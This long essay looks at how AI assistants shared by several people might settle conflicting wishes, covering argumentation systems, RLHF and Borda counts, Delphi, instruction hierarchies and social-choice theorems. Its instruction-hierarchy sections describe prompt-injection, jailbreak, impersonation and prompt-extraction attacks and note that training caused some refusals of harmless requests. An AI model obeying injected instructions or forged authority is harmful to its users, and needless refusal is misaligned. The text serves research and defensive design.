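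Whoever installs a shared system often ends up with the most authority over it, even if nobody intended that. If only one of two spouses can give a program instructions, it will report no conflict between them. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) summarises a study of 18 people by Geeng and Roesner, who found that smart homes reproduced existing power relations, such as those between parents and children, and gave the person who ran the system more functions than anyone else. *We Just Use What They Give Us* calls such people "pilots" and the others "passengers", and reports that homes reflect the pilots' values. In *Control in Context* (2026), one participant describes adding routines that a spouse cannot change. In Zeng and Roesner's study, one woman gave her husband the "child" role after he accidentally paired some devices several times.

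There is also evidence against using a single rule for all conflicts. In *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 197 people who owned smart devices, or were interested in owning them, about automatic routines that clash. For example, one routine might dim the lights for a film just as another brightens them for homework. No strategy that ignored the context always left people satisfied, and people's expectations often depended on their personal values. Answers about imagined scenarios are weaker evidence than behaviour, as the abandoned access rules show, but these answers fit what a mother called Nicole said in *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families use energy. She asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" and answered that the family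 first has to agree on what temperature is comfortable and whether children may decide for their own rooms.

### The Jiminy architecture

The designs so far take no account of reasons. Ana's instruction to book the lake counts the same whether her reason is that she likes the view or that Ben's doctor has told him to swim. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a program that does use reasons. It represents each stakeholder by that stakeholder's norms, written as if-then rules. The program combines these rules with observed facts to build arguments, and records which arguments attack which others. It then looks for the largest sets of arguments in which no member attacks another and any outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member in return. If more than one set qualifies, the program uses a ranking of values to choose between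 them.

One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

| Source | Argument | Values behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert us, and then leave the police out of it | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Manufacturer | We should do good to our customers, so don't report them unless the law requires it | Good to customers, privacy |
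| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so alert the police | Health, legality |
| Teenager | Medical use does not count as illegal | None |
| Sensors | This use is recreational | None |

The sensor evidence attacks the teenager's argument and nothing attacks the sensor evidence, so the teenager's argument is rejected. The law's argument conflicts with both the parents' and the manufacturer's. That leaves two sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Both include the sensor evidence, but one adds the law's argument and the other adds the parents' and the manufacturer's.

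The program uses a ranking of values rather than counting the stakeholders on each side. In the example, the ranking from highest to lowest is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers and health. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare the sets of values. Under what they call the democratic principle, a set is at least as good as its rival if, for every value in the rival set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The law's set passes because it includes legality, and the other set fails because none of its values ranks as high, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, a set is at least as good as its rival if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the rival set. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so both pass and the result is a tie.

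If responsibility and legality swapped places in the ranking, the police would not be involved under the democratic principle, even though the facts, norms and arguments would be the same. The decision therefore depends on a ranking and a principle of comparison, which somebody has to supply. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply value rankings when they approve a system for sale, though users might set their own for systems that can do little damage. The stakeholders must supply the norms. Laws are already written, but manufacturers and users would have to write down their own norms, and anyone who did so after reading the others' would have an unfair advantage.

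The newer program in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) no longer ranks values and does more to find agreement before putting one stakeholder above another. It first compares the conclusions that each stakeholder reaches separately. If these clash, it lets the stakeholders' arguments attack one another, and if that fails, it builds new arguments by combining rules from different stakeholders. Combining rules can settle a dispute, for example by revealing that the law permits an exception, but it can also add conflicts, as it does in the main example, where a smart speaker overhears evidence of a serious danger to society. If the conflict remains, the program uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. In the example, the law outranks the household when there is a danger, and otherwise the household comes first, so the speaker reports the threat. The paper assumes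 that someone has already supplied these precedence rules, and accepts that some dilemmas may remain even with them.

Jiminy's clearest advantage over a bare ranking is that it can explain a decision by showing which argument won and what defeated the others. It can also correct mistakes. If Cleo opposes the lake because she thinks it is closed, a notice that it is open removes her argument. But if she dislikes swimming, her argument and Ana's attack each other, and somebody must rank the two women or their values before the program can settle the conflict.

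Explanations also have a drawback. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Jiminy makes stakeholders reveal all their reasoning, which others may then use against them. A manufacturer with confidential agreements would therefore have a reason to put as little as possible into its stand-in. Cleo might do the same if her reason for avoiding the lake were medical. The architecture also needs many hand-written rules, and someone must anticipate the situations they cover.

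### Carrying out a trade-off and choosing one

Code can carry out a trade-off very reliably. With Cleo's weight at 2, the welfare formula gives 21 for the lake, 22 for the beach and 20 for the museum, so the program will choose the beach regardless of Ana's objections. Anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the calculation. But tests can only show whether the code follows its specification, not whether 2 is the right weight, because the weight is part of that specification.

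More sophisticated methods need the same kind of input. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a way to decide which conflicting norms an agent should keep, but the method is designed to work with whatever policy its user adopts for setting priorities. How a machine should decide when its actions affect several people is an open research problem, according to Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Part of the difficulty is comparing different people's preferences and deciding what to do about people who want to harm others. A programmer can give spiteful wishes a weight of zero in one line of code, but someone must first decide which wishes are spiteful.

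Using a language model doesn't settle what the right weight is either, and a formula's weights are at least visible, whereas the weights a model applies may be impossible to find. A model's advantage is only that it can take account of facts nobody thought to list, such as Cleo's allergic reaction, and interpret requests that fit none of the program's categories.

### Firm boundaries in code, judgement for the rest

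A hybrid uses code to block a few actions absolutely and a model to choose among the rest. Claude Tag works partly this way, since the model handles requests within limits that administrators set for each channel. Liao and colleagues describe similar roles for Jiminy in their 2023 paper. As a "governor", it blocks every action it has not recommended. As an "advisor", it can constrain the agent in certain sensitive situations and leave other decisions to the agent's own ethical reasoning. They did not test these arrangements.

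The order of the steps matters. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an agent, designed by Neufeld, that learns to estimate the reward and the number of norm violations to expect from each action. It discards the actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. If it instead subtracted a penalty for each violation, a large enough reward could outweigh any norm. The limit is still only as reliable as the agent's learned estimates, which may be wrong. A program that checks a bank balance or a name on a list doesn't need such estimates.

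In the household, the model could suggest outings, propose compromises and write messages, while code capped the spending and kept Cleo's ratings private. The safest way to keep the ratings private is to leave them out of the model's input whenever it talks to Ana, because it cannot reveal what it has not received. A separate program could use the ratings to choose the outing and give the model only the result. Ana might still infer something from the choice, and without the ratings the model could not look for an alternative that suited Cleo better.

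A boundary belongs in code if a program can check it without interpretation, and if one breach would do more harm than many needless refusals. A program can easily check "spend no more than $200", but not "don't upset anyone". For likely breaches of etiquette, Zeng and Roesner suggest that the app could show an "Are you sure?" prompt, such as when someone tries to switch a device in another person's bedroom, and then let them go ahead. Firm boundaries must also cover every way of controlling a device, or a visitor could get around the app's limits by giving voice commands to an Amazon Echo.

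Exceptions are the hardest part of a hybrid to design. If the access list keeps Cleo's medical notes private, Ana can't get them during the allergic reaction, and Cleo can't approve a request while unconscious. The household could let the model release the notes in an emergency, but then Cleo's privacy would depend on how well the model recognises emergencies, and Ana could invent one. Cleo could also put Ana on the list in advance, but that would give Ana access on ordinary days as well.

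## Can an assistant learn the right conduct from labelled examples?

People can often recognise an emergency that they could not have defined in advance. The household that couldn't write a safe exception for Cleo's medical notes could still judge, story by story, whether the assistant should have shown them to Ana. Supervised learning uses this ability. People label many such stories with the answers they think are right, without having to define an emergency or put a number on Cleo's privacy. But labellers disagree, and training has to produce some behaviour from their conflicting labels.

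### What training does with a split vote

Suppose a 15-year-old tells the family's assistant that he has been skipping school and asks it not to tell anyone. His mother then asks the assistant whether anything is wrong. Of a hundred people who label the case, sixty choose "tell the parent" and forty choose "keep the teenager's confidence".

During training, the model gives each possible answer a probability. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ (theta), to maximise

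Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the description of case i, yᵢ is its label, and P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that label given the description. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for language models, which adds up the log-probability of each successive piece of the answer. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is large when the model assigns nearly all the probability to an answer that a labeller rejected.

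If the model gives "tell the parent" a probability of p, its average score on the hundred labels is 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p). The score is highest at p = 0.6, where its slope, 0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p), is zero. With natural logarithms, the score is −0.673 at p = 0.6 and −0.984 at p = 0.9, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1. So the best-fitting model reproduces the vote, giving 60% to telling the parent and 40% to keeping the confidence.

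The assistant still has to choose whether to tell the parent. If it picks an answer at random using these probabilities, two teenagers with the same secret will get different treatment by luck. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will tell every mother, just as it would if 51 or 99 of the labellers had said so. Always telling the parent matches 60% of the labels, whereas picking at random matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so a developer who relies on ordinary accuracy tests ends up with majority rule, although nobody proposed it.

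Whether the majority should win depends on why the other forty disagreed. Some may have pictured a violent home, which the description didn't rule out. A fuller description would let the model learn to answer differently for violent and safe homes. Others may believe that a 15-year-old is entitled to confide in someone. More labels would measure that disagreement more precisely but would not settle it.

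Bao and colleagues point out that developers sometimes filter out examples from alignment datasets when labellers agree too little, treating the disagreement as noise. This makes sense when the labellers were careless. But when the disagreement is real, the model isn't trained on the cases that divide people, which a shared assistant will often encounter.

### From comparisons to a single score

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write the right one, so developers train a reward model on these choices. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

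The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on their scores, u(a) and u(b):

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. For each comparison, the training loss is −log P(winner preferred to loser), and the scores are adjusted to minimize the total loss. If 60% of people prefer telling the parent, that response ends up about 0.41 points ahead, because log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.41. An assistant trained only to get the highest score would then always tell the parent.

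With more than two options, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when people's choices depend on something the reward model cannot see, which they call hidden context. The identity of the person choosing is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. They proved that the reward model then ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which for m options is

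BC(a) = (1/m) × Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all the options, and comparing an option with itself counts as ½. The Borda count is an option's average share of wins across all these comparisons. Elections that use this method give a candidate no points for last place on a ballot, one for second-to-last, and so on, which produces the same ranking.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing too large. Against the same field, a higher score always predicts more wins, so the options with the most wins get the highest scores.

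Suppose five people compare the three outings. Three prefer the lake to the beach and the beach to the museum. The other two put the beach first, the museum second and the lake last.

| Outing | Preferred to lake | Preferred to beach | Preferred to museum | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Beach | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Museum | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The beach ranks first, although most people prefer the lake to either alternative. A reward model fitted to these figures scores the beach about 0.3 points above the lake, so it predicts that 58% of people would choose the beach, but 60% chose the lake. A single score for each outing cannot reproduce all three comparisons.

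The beach is a reasonable choice, since it is nobody's least favourite. But the developer never decided to prefer compromises to majority favourites. The lake would also have won if the museum had not been an option, and letting a losing option change the result is one of the known faults of this voting rule.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot is trained to leave the information out. Suppose that showing it loses one point for each of 80% of users and gains ten for each of the other 20%. Showing it is then worth 1.2 points per user on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but users reject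 it in four comparisons out of five.

A better analysis of the same data would not reliably fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. In Ana, Ben and Cleo's household, for example, Cleo would make the same choices if the museum were worth 50 to her instead of 5.

They also found that pooling works well under some conditions. If the hidden influences act like random noise that is independent and equally large for every option, the reward model still ranks the options by average utility. This fairly describes labellers who are sometimes tired or inattentive, but not a minority with a great deal at stake. Playing down strong preferences can also be an advantage because, as they note, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

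### What changes when people share the assistant

All this applies to a chatbot with millions of separate users, each of whom gets a separate answer. A shared assistant adds several difficulties.

An assistant's training data usually comes from conversations with one person. As Yang and colleagues describe, the standard format has one role each for the system's standing instructions, the user and the assistant. When several people take part, developers put all their messages into the single user role, with a name in front of each. The model can read the names, but this format makes it easier for one person to impersonate another. For example, Ben could type a line that begins with Ana's name and withdraws her request. Giving each person a separate role, which the software fills in, would prevent this.

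A label is also tied to a particular group of people. Suppose someone labels the household's case "lake". If a friend joins who would love the museum and hates water, the right answer may change even though Ana, Ben and Cleo still want the same things. The model can still answer correctly if it has learned the principle behind the label, but "lake" fits "follow the majority", "choose the highest total" and "do what Ana wants" equally well. Other cases can distinguish between these principles. If two people rate the cinema 6 and the park 5, and a third rates the cinema 1 and the park 9, the majority favours the cinema but the park has the higher total, by 19 to 13. A developer could collect many such cases, but the model will learn a consistent principle from them only if the labellers have one.

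A label also does not record whose interest gave way, or why. One labeller may choose "tell the parent" about a teenager's secret because parents are entitled to know, and another because the teenager needs help. They will disagree when the secret is harmless and the parent would merely like to know it. To teach the distinction, the developer would have to ask labellers for their reasons, for example by having them state whose interest should yield and what would change their minds. Yang and colleagues observe that training with a single user and a single objective provides no rule for such conflicts. They warn that a model may instead favour whoever writes most assertively or whichever role comes up most often.

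Finally, people change their behaviour in response to what the assistant does. The labellers judged a case in which the teenager had confided in it. If the assistant tells his mother, he will probably stop confiding, and it will have nothing to tell her next time. Sixty labellers may therefore have been right about this case and still have taught the assistant a policy that eventually leaves everyone worse off. Training labels for separate cases cannot show this, because each case ends with the assistant's answer. A developer would need to follow real families over time or have labellers judge whole policies.

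Training can also change what people are judging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) contrasts it with an election, which has a fixed list of candidates. A language model can produce an enormous range of responses, and it changes while developers are still collecting people's judgements of it. Comparisons of an early version's responses may therefore provide little information about a later version.

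### The Delphi experiment

The best-known attempt to learn moral judgement from labels is Delphi, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Users typed in a short description and Delphi returned a verdict. It rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. So it had learned that some interests outweigh others, without anyone writing a rule for these cases.

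*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched the labels 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Neither GPT model had been trained on the dataset, so part of Delphi's lead may come from knowing how these particular labellers tended to answer. Delphi reached 86.9% with just 0.1% of the training examples, which suggests that most of the test was fairly easy, and one of the source datasets deliberately contained only unambiguous cases. The 92.8% accuracy is therefore little evidence of how the system would handle a dispute that splits people 60 to 40.

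Delphi made some mistakes that people would hardly ever make. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes several from the original study. Delphi rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. It also rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". A high average score can hide errors like these, because almost nobody would think to put such questions in a test. The article attributes the errors to the system's difficulty in picking out the morally relevant parts of a question, and argues that crowdsourced judgements could still work with a better learner. That seems right for the cat and genocide questions, where almost all labellers would agree on the answer.

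A better learner would not fix the errors that came from the labellers. Most of the judgements came from educated white Americans. Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on about 8,000 statements that people of various identities have a basic human right, such as owning property. It disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements but about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups, with the strongest bias against poorer ones. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Delphi had evidently learned something about what its labellers hoped for as well as what they saw around them.

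Replying to the original study, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a perfectly trained system of this kind could at best reproduce a poll of its labellers at the time they supplied the labels. They see ethics as something people work out through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's judgements and do not endorse those judgements as correct. Talat and colleagues reply that an answer of "it's wrong" from any system is a statement about what people ought to do. Their objection applies more strongly to a household assistant, because it would act on the verdict.

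Jiang and colleagues themselves concluded that examples need to be supplemented with principles. In one version they added judgements on topics where the public demonstration had gone wrong, which cut disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used a program to find the final verdict that contradicted as few of them as possible. Both repairs required the researchers to decide which learned judgements needed correcting.

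### Where the right answer is known in advance

Training on examples works much better when nobody has to vote on the labels. The main case is the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the sources of text a model reads by authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the application developer's standing instructions above the user's messages, and the user's messages above the output of tools such as web searches. The ranking is meant to stop attacks such as an incoming email that contains an instruction to forward the user's entire inbox to a stranger.

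They generated the training examples from the ranking. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not continue. The input format always marked the source of each message, and the ranking always determined the right answer.

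Wallace and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using supervised training and human feedback. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. However, the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

Follow-up tests in 2025 were less encouraging. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), models tested on the IHEval benchmark did much worse when instructions from different levels conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt hardly helped. Another study, *Control Illusion*, found that models responded more to social signs of authority in the text than to the intended hierarchy. An assistant might therefore comply more readily with an employee who writes "the CEO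 requires this" than with one who relies on the official ranking.

More training has since produced large gains. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the right response by going down the ranking from the top. The model starts with all possible responses and, at each level, keeps only those that satisfy that level's instructions. If that would leave none, it ignores that level. For example, if the operator wants short answers and the user asks for French, the user gets a short answer in French. If the user asks for a long answer, the model ignores that request.

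Guo and colleagues used this rule to train GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. A second model kept generating new attacks, and a small program checked whether each response had obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model did modestly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The researchers left out every task that a program could not grade objectively, so they did not directly train the model on the ambiguous conflicts that arise in a household.

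The model also learns mainly what the examples cover. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, such as "summarise this paper", from constraints, such as "use three bullet points". Two existing training sets contained no examples in which one goal conflicted with another. The researchers made 9,544 such examples from artificial pairs of text-processing commands, in which each command is to transform the message that contains the other. They measured the share of its usual performance that a model kept when a lower-ranking instruction interfered. Training on the new examples raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for one small model and 19.4 for another.

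The training sets missed an entire kind of conflict, which is a reason for caution, but it is encouraging that practice on contrived puzzles in English carried over to realistic tasks in six languages. Practice at ranking operators above users may still not carry over to conflicts between users, because no ranking applies there.

Standard hierarchies treat all users as equals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom write in the same user role. They gave each instruction a priority number, with up to twelve levels, and found that the leading models of April 2026 got only about 40% of tasks completely right. A single mistake among several instructions counted as failure. The test also assumed that somebody had already assigned the priorities. When instructions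 had equal priority, the models were told to follow the later one, which rewards people for resending theirs.

Without a priority number, the order of conflicting instructions may determine which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and changed only how the text reached them. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. At most 3% of the replies that obeyed either instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged, judging by a search for typical phrases.

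Laddha and colleagues did not test two members of a household. But existing software often combines several people's messages into one, so an assistant could follow Ana's request over Cleo's simply because it came first, and Cleo might never learn of the conflict. Their results also support the case for training. When an operator's instruction came first and conflicted with a later one, each of Alibaba's Qwen models followed the later one in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow a hierarchy, followed the operator's instruction in most of the cases where they acted at all. The two families differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training made the difference.

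### Predicting the spread of opinion

A developer can also train a model to represent disagreement instead of reducing it to one answer. The 60/40 model of the teenager's case succeeds at this because it correctly predicts how labellers divide. Its predictions would be useful for judging how controversial a decision is. An assistant could, for example, ask the family before acting whenever the predicted split is close.

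Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model along these lines, which gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on comparisons in which half the labellers had chosen the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, and the data did not record which criterion each labeller had used. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. One version of the new model cut this to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at recognising helpful responses was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When they judged responses in the usual way, the same version did worse than the ordinary model on the jailbreak prompts, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from penalising responses that divided people.

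Setting the level of caution again favours some people over others. If such a model recovered the household's actual utilities, choosing the outing with the highest average score would select the lake, while choosing the one with the highest minimum score would select the museum. The developer who sets this level therefore chooses between Ana's preferred rule and Cleo's, though they may be thinking only about jailbreaks.

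A model can also take account of who is asking. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish matching the overall spread of opinion in a population from answering accurately for a particular group or point of view. They show that a model can match the overall spread and still make large errors about particular groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of parents and teenagers, and 80% of the parents and 20% of the teenagers would want the assistant to tell. A model that swapped the two figures would still predict the correct overall figure of 50%. They also warn that a model may fall back on stereotypes when it is told someone's demographic group. For a household, it would be safer to learn from what each person has said and chosen.

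Knowing who is asking largely solves the Pell Grant problem, since the chatbot can show the information only to the students who need it. Knowing this helps less when everyone must share one outcome, as Ana, Ben and Cleo must.

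## Can the parties' preferences be combined into one?

An assistant that must choose one outing for Ana, Ben and Cleo could merge their preferences into a single set, then act on that set as if it belonged to one person. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Three of the best-known rules each result in a different outing for this household.

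| Outing | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Beach | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | **189** | 3 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

The sum counts a point equally whoever gets it, so Ana's and Ben's enjoyment of the lake outweighs Cleo's dislike of it. The product favors more even utilities. Moving from the lake to the beach lowers Ana's utility by a tenth and Ben's by two ninths, but it triples Cleo's, so the product more than doubles. The last rule compares only the lowest utility in each outing and picks the outing where it is highest.

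*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives both the sum of utilities and the lowest utility as objectives that a robot serving several people could maximise. Neither is obviously right. Maximising the sum will sacrifice one person for small gains to many others, while the lowest-utility rule can impose large losses on others for a small gain to the worst-off person. If Cleo's rating of the beach rose to 4.9, the lowest-utility rule would still choose the museum, and Ana would lose four points and Ben two so that Cleo could gain a tenth of a point.

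### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All these calculations assume that Cleo's points are worth the same as Ana's. The usual way to measure utilities is to ask people about gambles. Cleo's ratings of 1, 3 and 5 mean that she is indifferent between a day at the beach and a coin toss between the lake and the museum. Ana would give up the beach only for a gamble that gives her at least an 80% chance of the lake and otherwise the museum, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Such answers show the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's utilities. But ratings of 2, 6 and 10, or of 11, 13 and 15, would describe Cleo's choices just as well as 1, 3 and 5.

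Suppose the assistant uses 2, 6 and 10 for Cleo's utilities. The beach now has the highest sum, with 22 against 21 and 20, just as it did when Cleo had a weight of 2. The lowest utilities become 2, 6 and 5, so the result under that rule also changes to the beach. Every product doubles, so the beach still has the highest product. Doubling Cleo's utilities has changed the result under two of the three rules, although her choices could never reveal the scale of her utilities.

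The product has a different weakness, which is that it needs a meaningful zero. If the assistant adds 10 to each of Cleo's ratings, the lake still has the highest sum, but the products become 990, 819 and 375, so the lake now has the highest product too. In bargaining theory, which made this rule famous, zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree, which here might mean staying at home. The assistant can at least ask about that. If Cleo would rather stay at home than go to the lake, her gain from the lake is negative and the rule excludes the lake.

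A developer could try to avoid the problem by putting everyone's ratings on the same scale. Fickinger and colleagues assume in one of their models that each person's utilities have the same total. Rescaling the household's ratings so that each person's add up to 1 gives about 0.96 for the lake, 1.04 for the beach and 1.00 for the museum, so the beach wins. Another natural method sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. That gives 2.0 for the lake, 1.8 for the beach and 1.0 for the museum, so the lake wins. Both methods sound neutral, but the choice between them determines where the household goes.

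People do compare how much an outcome matters to different people. A parent can usually tell that one child is disappointed and another is distraught. The parent relies on their faces, their past behaviour and what each would give up. An assistant could use similar evidence, but somebody has to decide how to convert it into scores.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that favours weighted sums. Applied to an assistant, it has these assumptions:

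- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so they prefer whichever gamble has the higher average utility for them.
- The assistant's own preferences over gambles satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the assistant. If nobody prefers gamble B to gamble A and at least one person prefers A, the assistant prefers A.

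Everyone must also agree on the probabilities, and the theorem can fail when they don't. Under these assumptions, the assistant must rank outcomes by

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a positive weight.

Adding a cinema worth 7 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 2.8 to Cleo shows why the product fails these conditions. A coin toss between the lake and the museum is worth 7.5, 7 and 3 to them on average, so all three prefer the toss to the cinema. An assistant that maximises the average product gives the cinema 117.6 and the toss 107.5, the average of 90 and 125, so it would choose the cinema even though all three prefer the toss.

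The assistant could instead multiply the parties' average utilities, which gives the toss 7.5 × 7 × 3 = 157.5. It would then rank the toss above the cinema, as the parties do. But it would also rank the toss above both the lake and the museum. This violates the axioms, which require the toss's value to be an average of the values of the lake and the museum, so it cannot exceed both.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a serious objection to the assumption about the group's preferences in 1967. He argued that a group may have good reason to prefer a coin toss to either outcome, because the toss gives everyone a fair chance. However, an assistant with this preference has a practical problem. When the coin selects the lake, which scores only 90, the assistant will prefer to toss again.

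If a shared assistant handles risk consistently and respects unanimous preferences, the theorem implies that it gives each person a weight, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also doesn't require comparing people's utilities, because doubling Cleo's ratings and halving her weight leaves the assistant's choices unchanged. But judging whether her weight is fair does require that comparison.

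### Arrow's theorem

Assistants often know only how people rank the options. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. With at least two people (but finitely many) and at least three options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Consistency.** The group's ranking covers all the options and has no cycles.
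- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose that on another weekend the household's rankings are as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
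|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake | Beach | Museum |
| Ben | Beach | Museum | Lake |
| Cleo | Museum | Lake | Beach |

Suppose an assistant is choosing an outing for three people. Two of them prefer the lake to the beach, two prefer the beach to the museum, and two prefer the museum to the lake. Whichever place the assistant chooses, a majority would rather go to one of the others.

The same rankings show why no other rule can satisfy every condition. Call a group of people *decisive* if the household follows them whenever they agree about two options. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together. They both prefer the beach to the museum, so the household must rank the beach above the museum. If it also ranks the beach above the lake, it has followed Ben alone, since Ana and Cleo prefer the lake. If it doesn't, the lake ranks at least as high as the beach and therefore above the museum. The household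 has then followed Ana alone, since Ben and Cleo prefer the museum to the lake.

Independence means that whoever prevailed on those two options will still prevail on them however people rank the other options. A longer argument extends this to every pair of options, so any decisive group of two people contains one person who is decisive alone. By the same reasoning, larger decisive groups also contain such a person. Unanimity makes the whole household a decisive group, so the household must have a dictator.

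The theorem shows that no rule based on rankings can meet all five conditions for every household, but a particular household may have no problem. In the original example, majorities prefer the lake to the beach and the beach to the museum, which is consistent. An assistant also needs only one choice, not a complete ranking, though related theorems limit rules for single choices too.

### Ways round Arrow's theorem

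One option is to weaken the conditions, as the Borda count does by giving up independence. With the household's original rankings, the lake gets 4 points, the beach 3 and the museum 2. If the assistant then finds two more beaches, and everyone ranks them immediately below the first one, the original beach gets 9 points and the lake 8. The household now goes to the beach just because the assistant searched more thoroughly for beaches.

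When a reward model is trained on pooled comparisons, its scores can depend on how many slightly different wordings of the same answer the training data contains. That number reflects how developers sampled the responses more than what people want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but somebody must still decide which responses count as similar.

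Choosing at random is another way to weaken the conditions. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or mixture of options beats it on average in majority comparisons. In the weekend with the cycle, each outing gets a probability of one third. In the original example, the lake beats every other outing, so the lottery always picks it and doesn't help Cleo.

The developer could also rely on structure in people's preferences. If the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, majority voting produces no cycles. The household's original preferences fit this pattern, with the lake at one end, the museum at the other and the beach between them. The rankings in the cycle don't fit any such line, because whichever outing is in the middle is somebody's least favourite.

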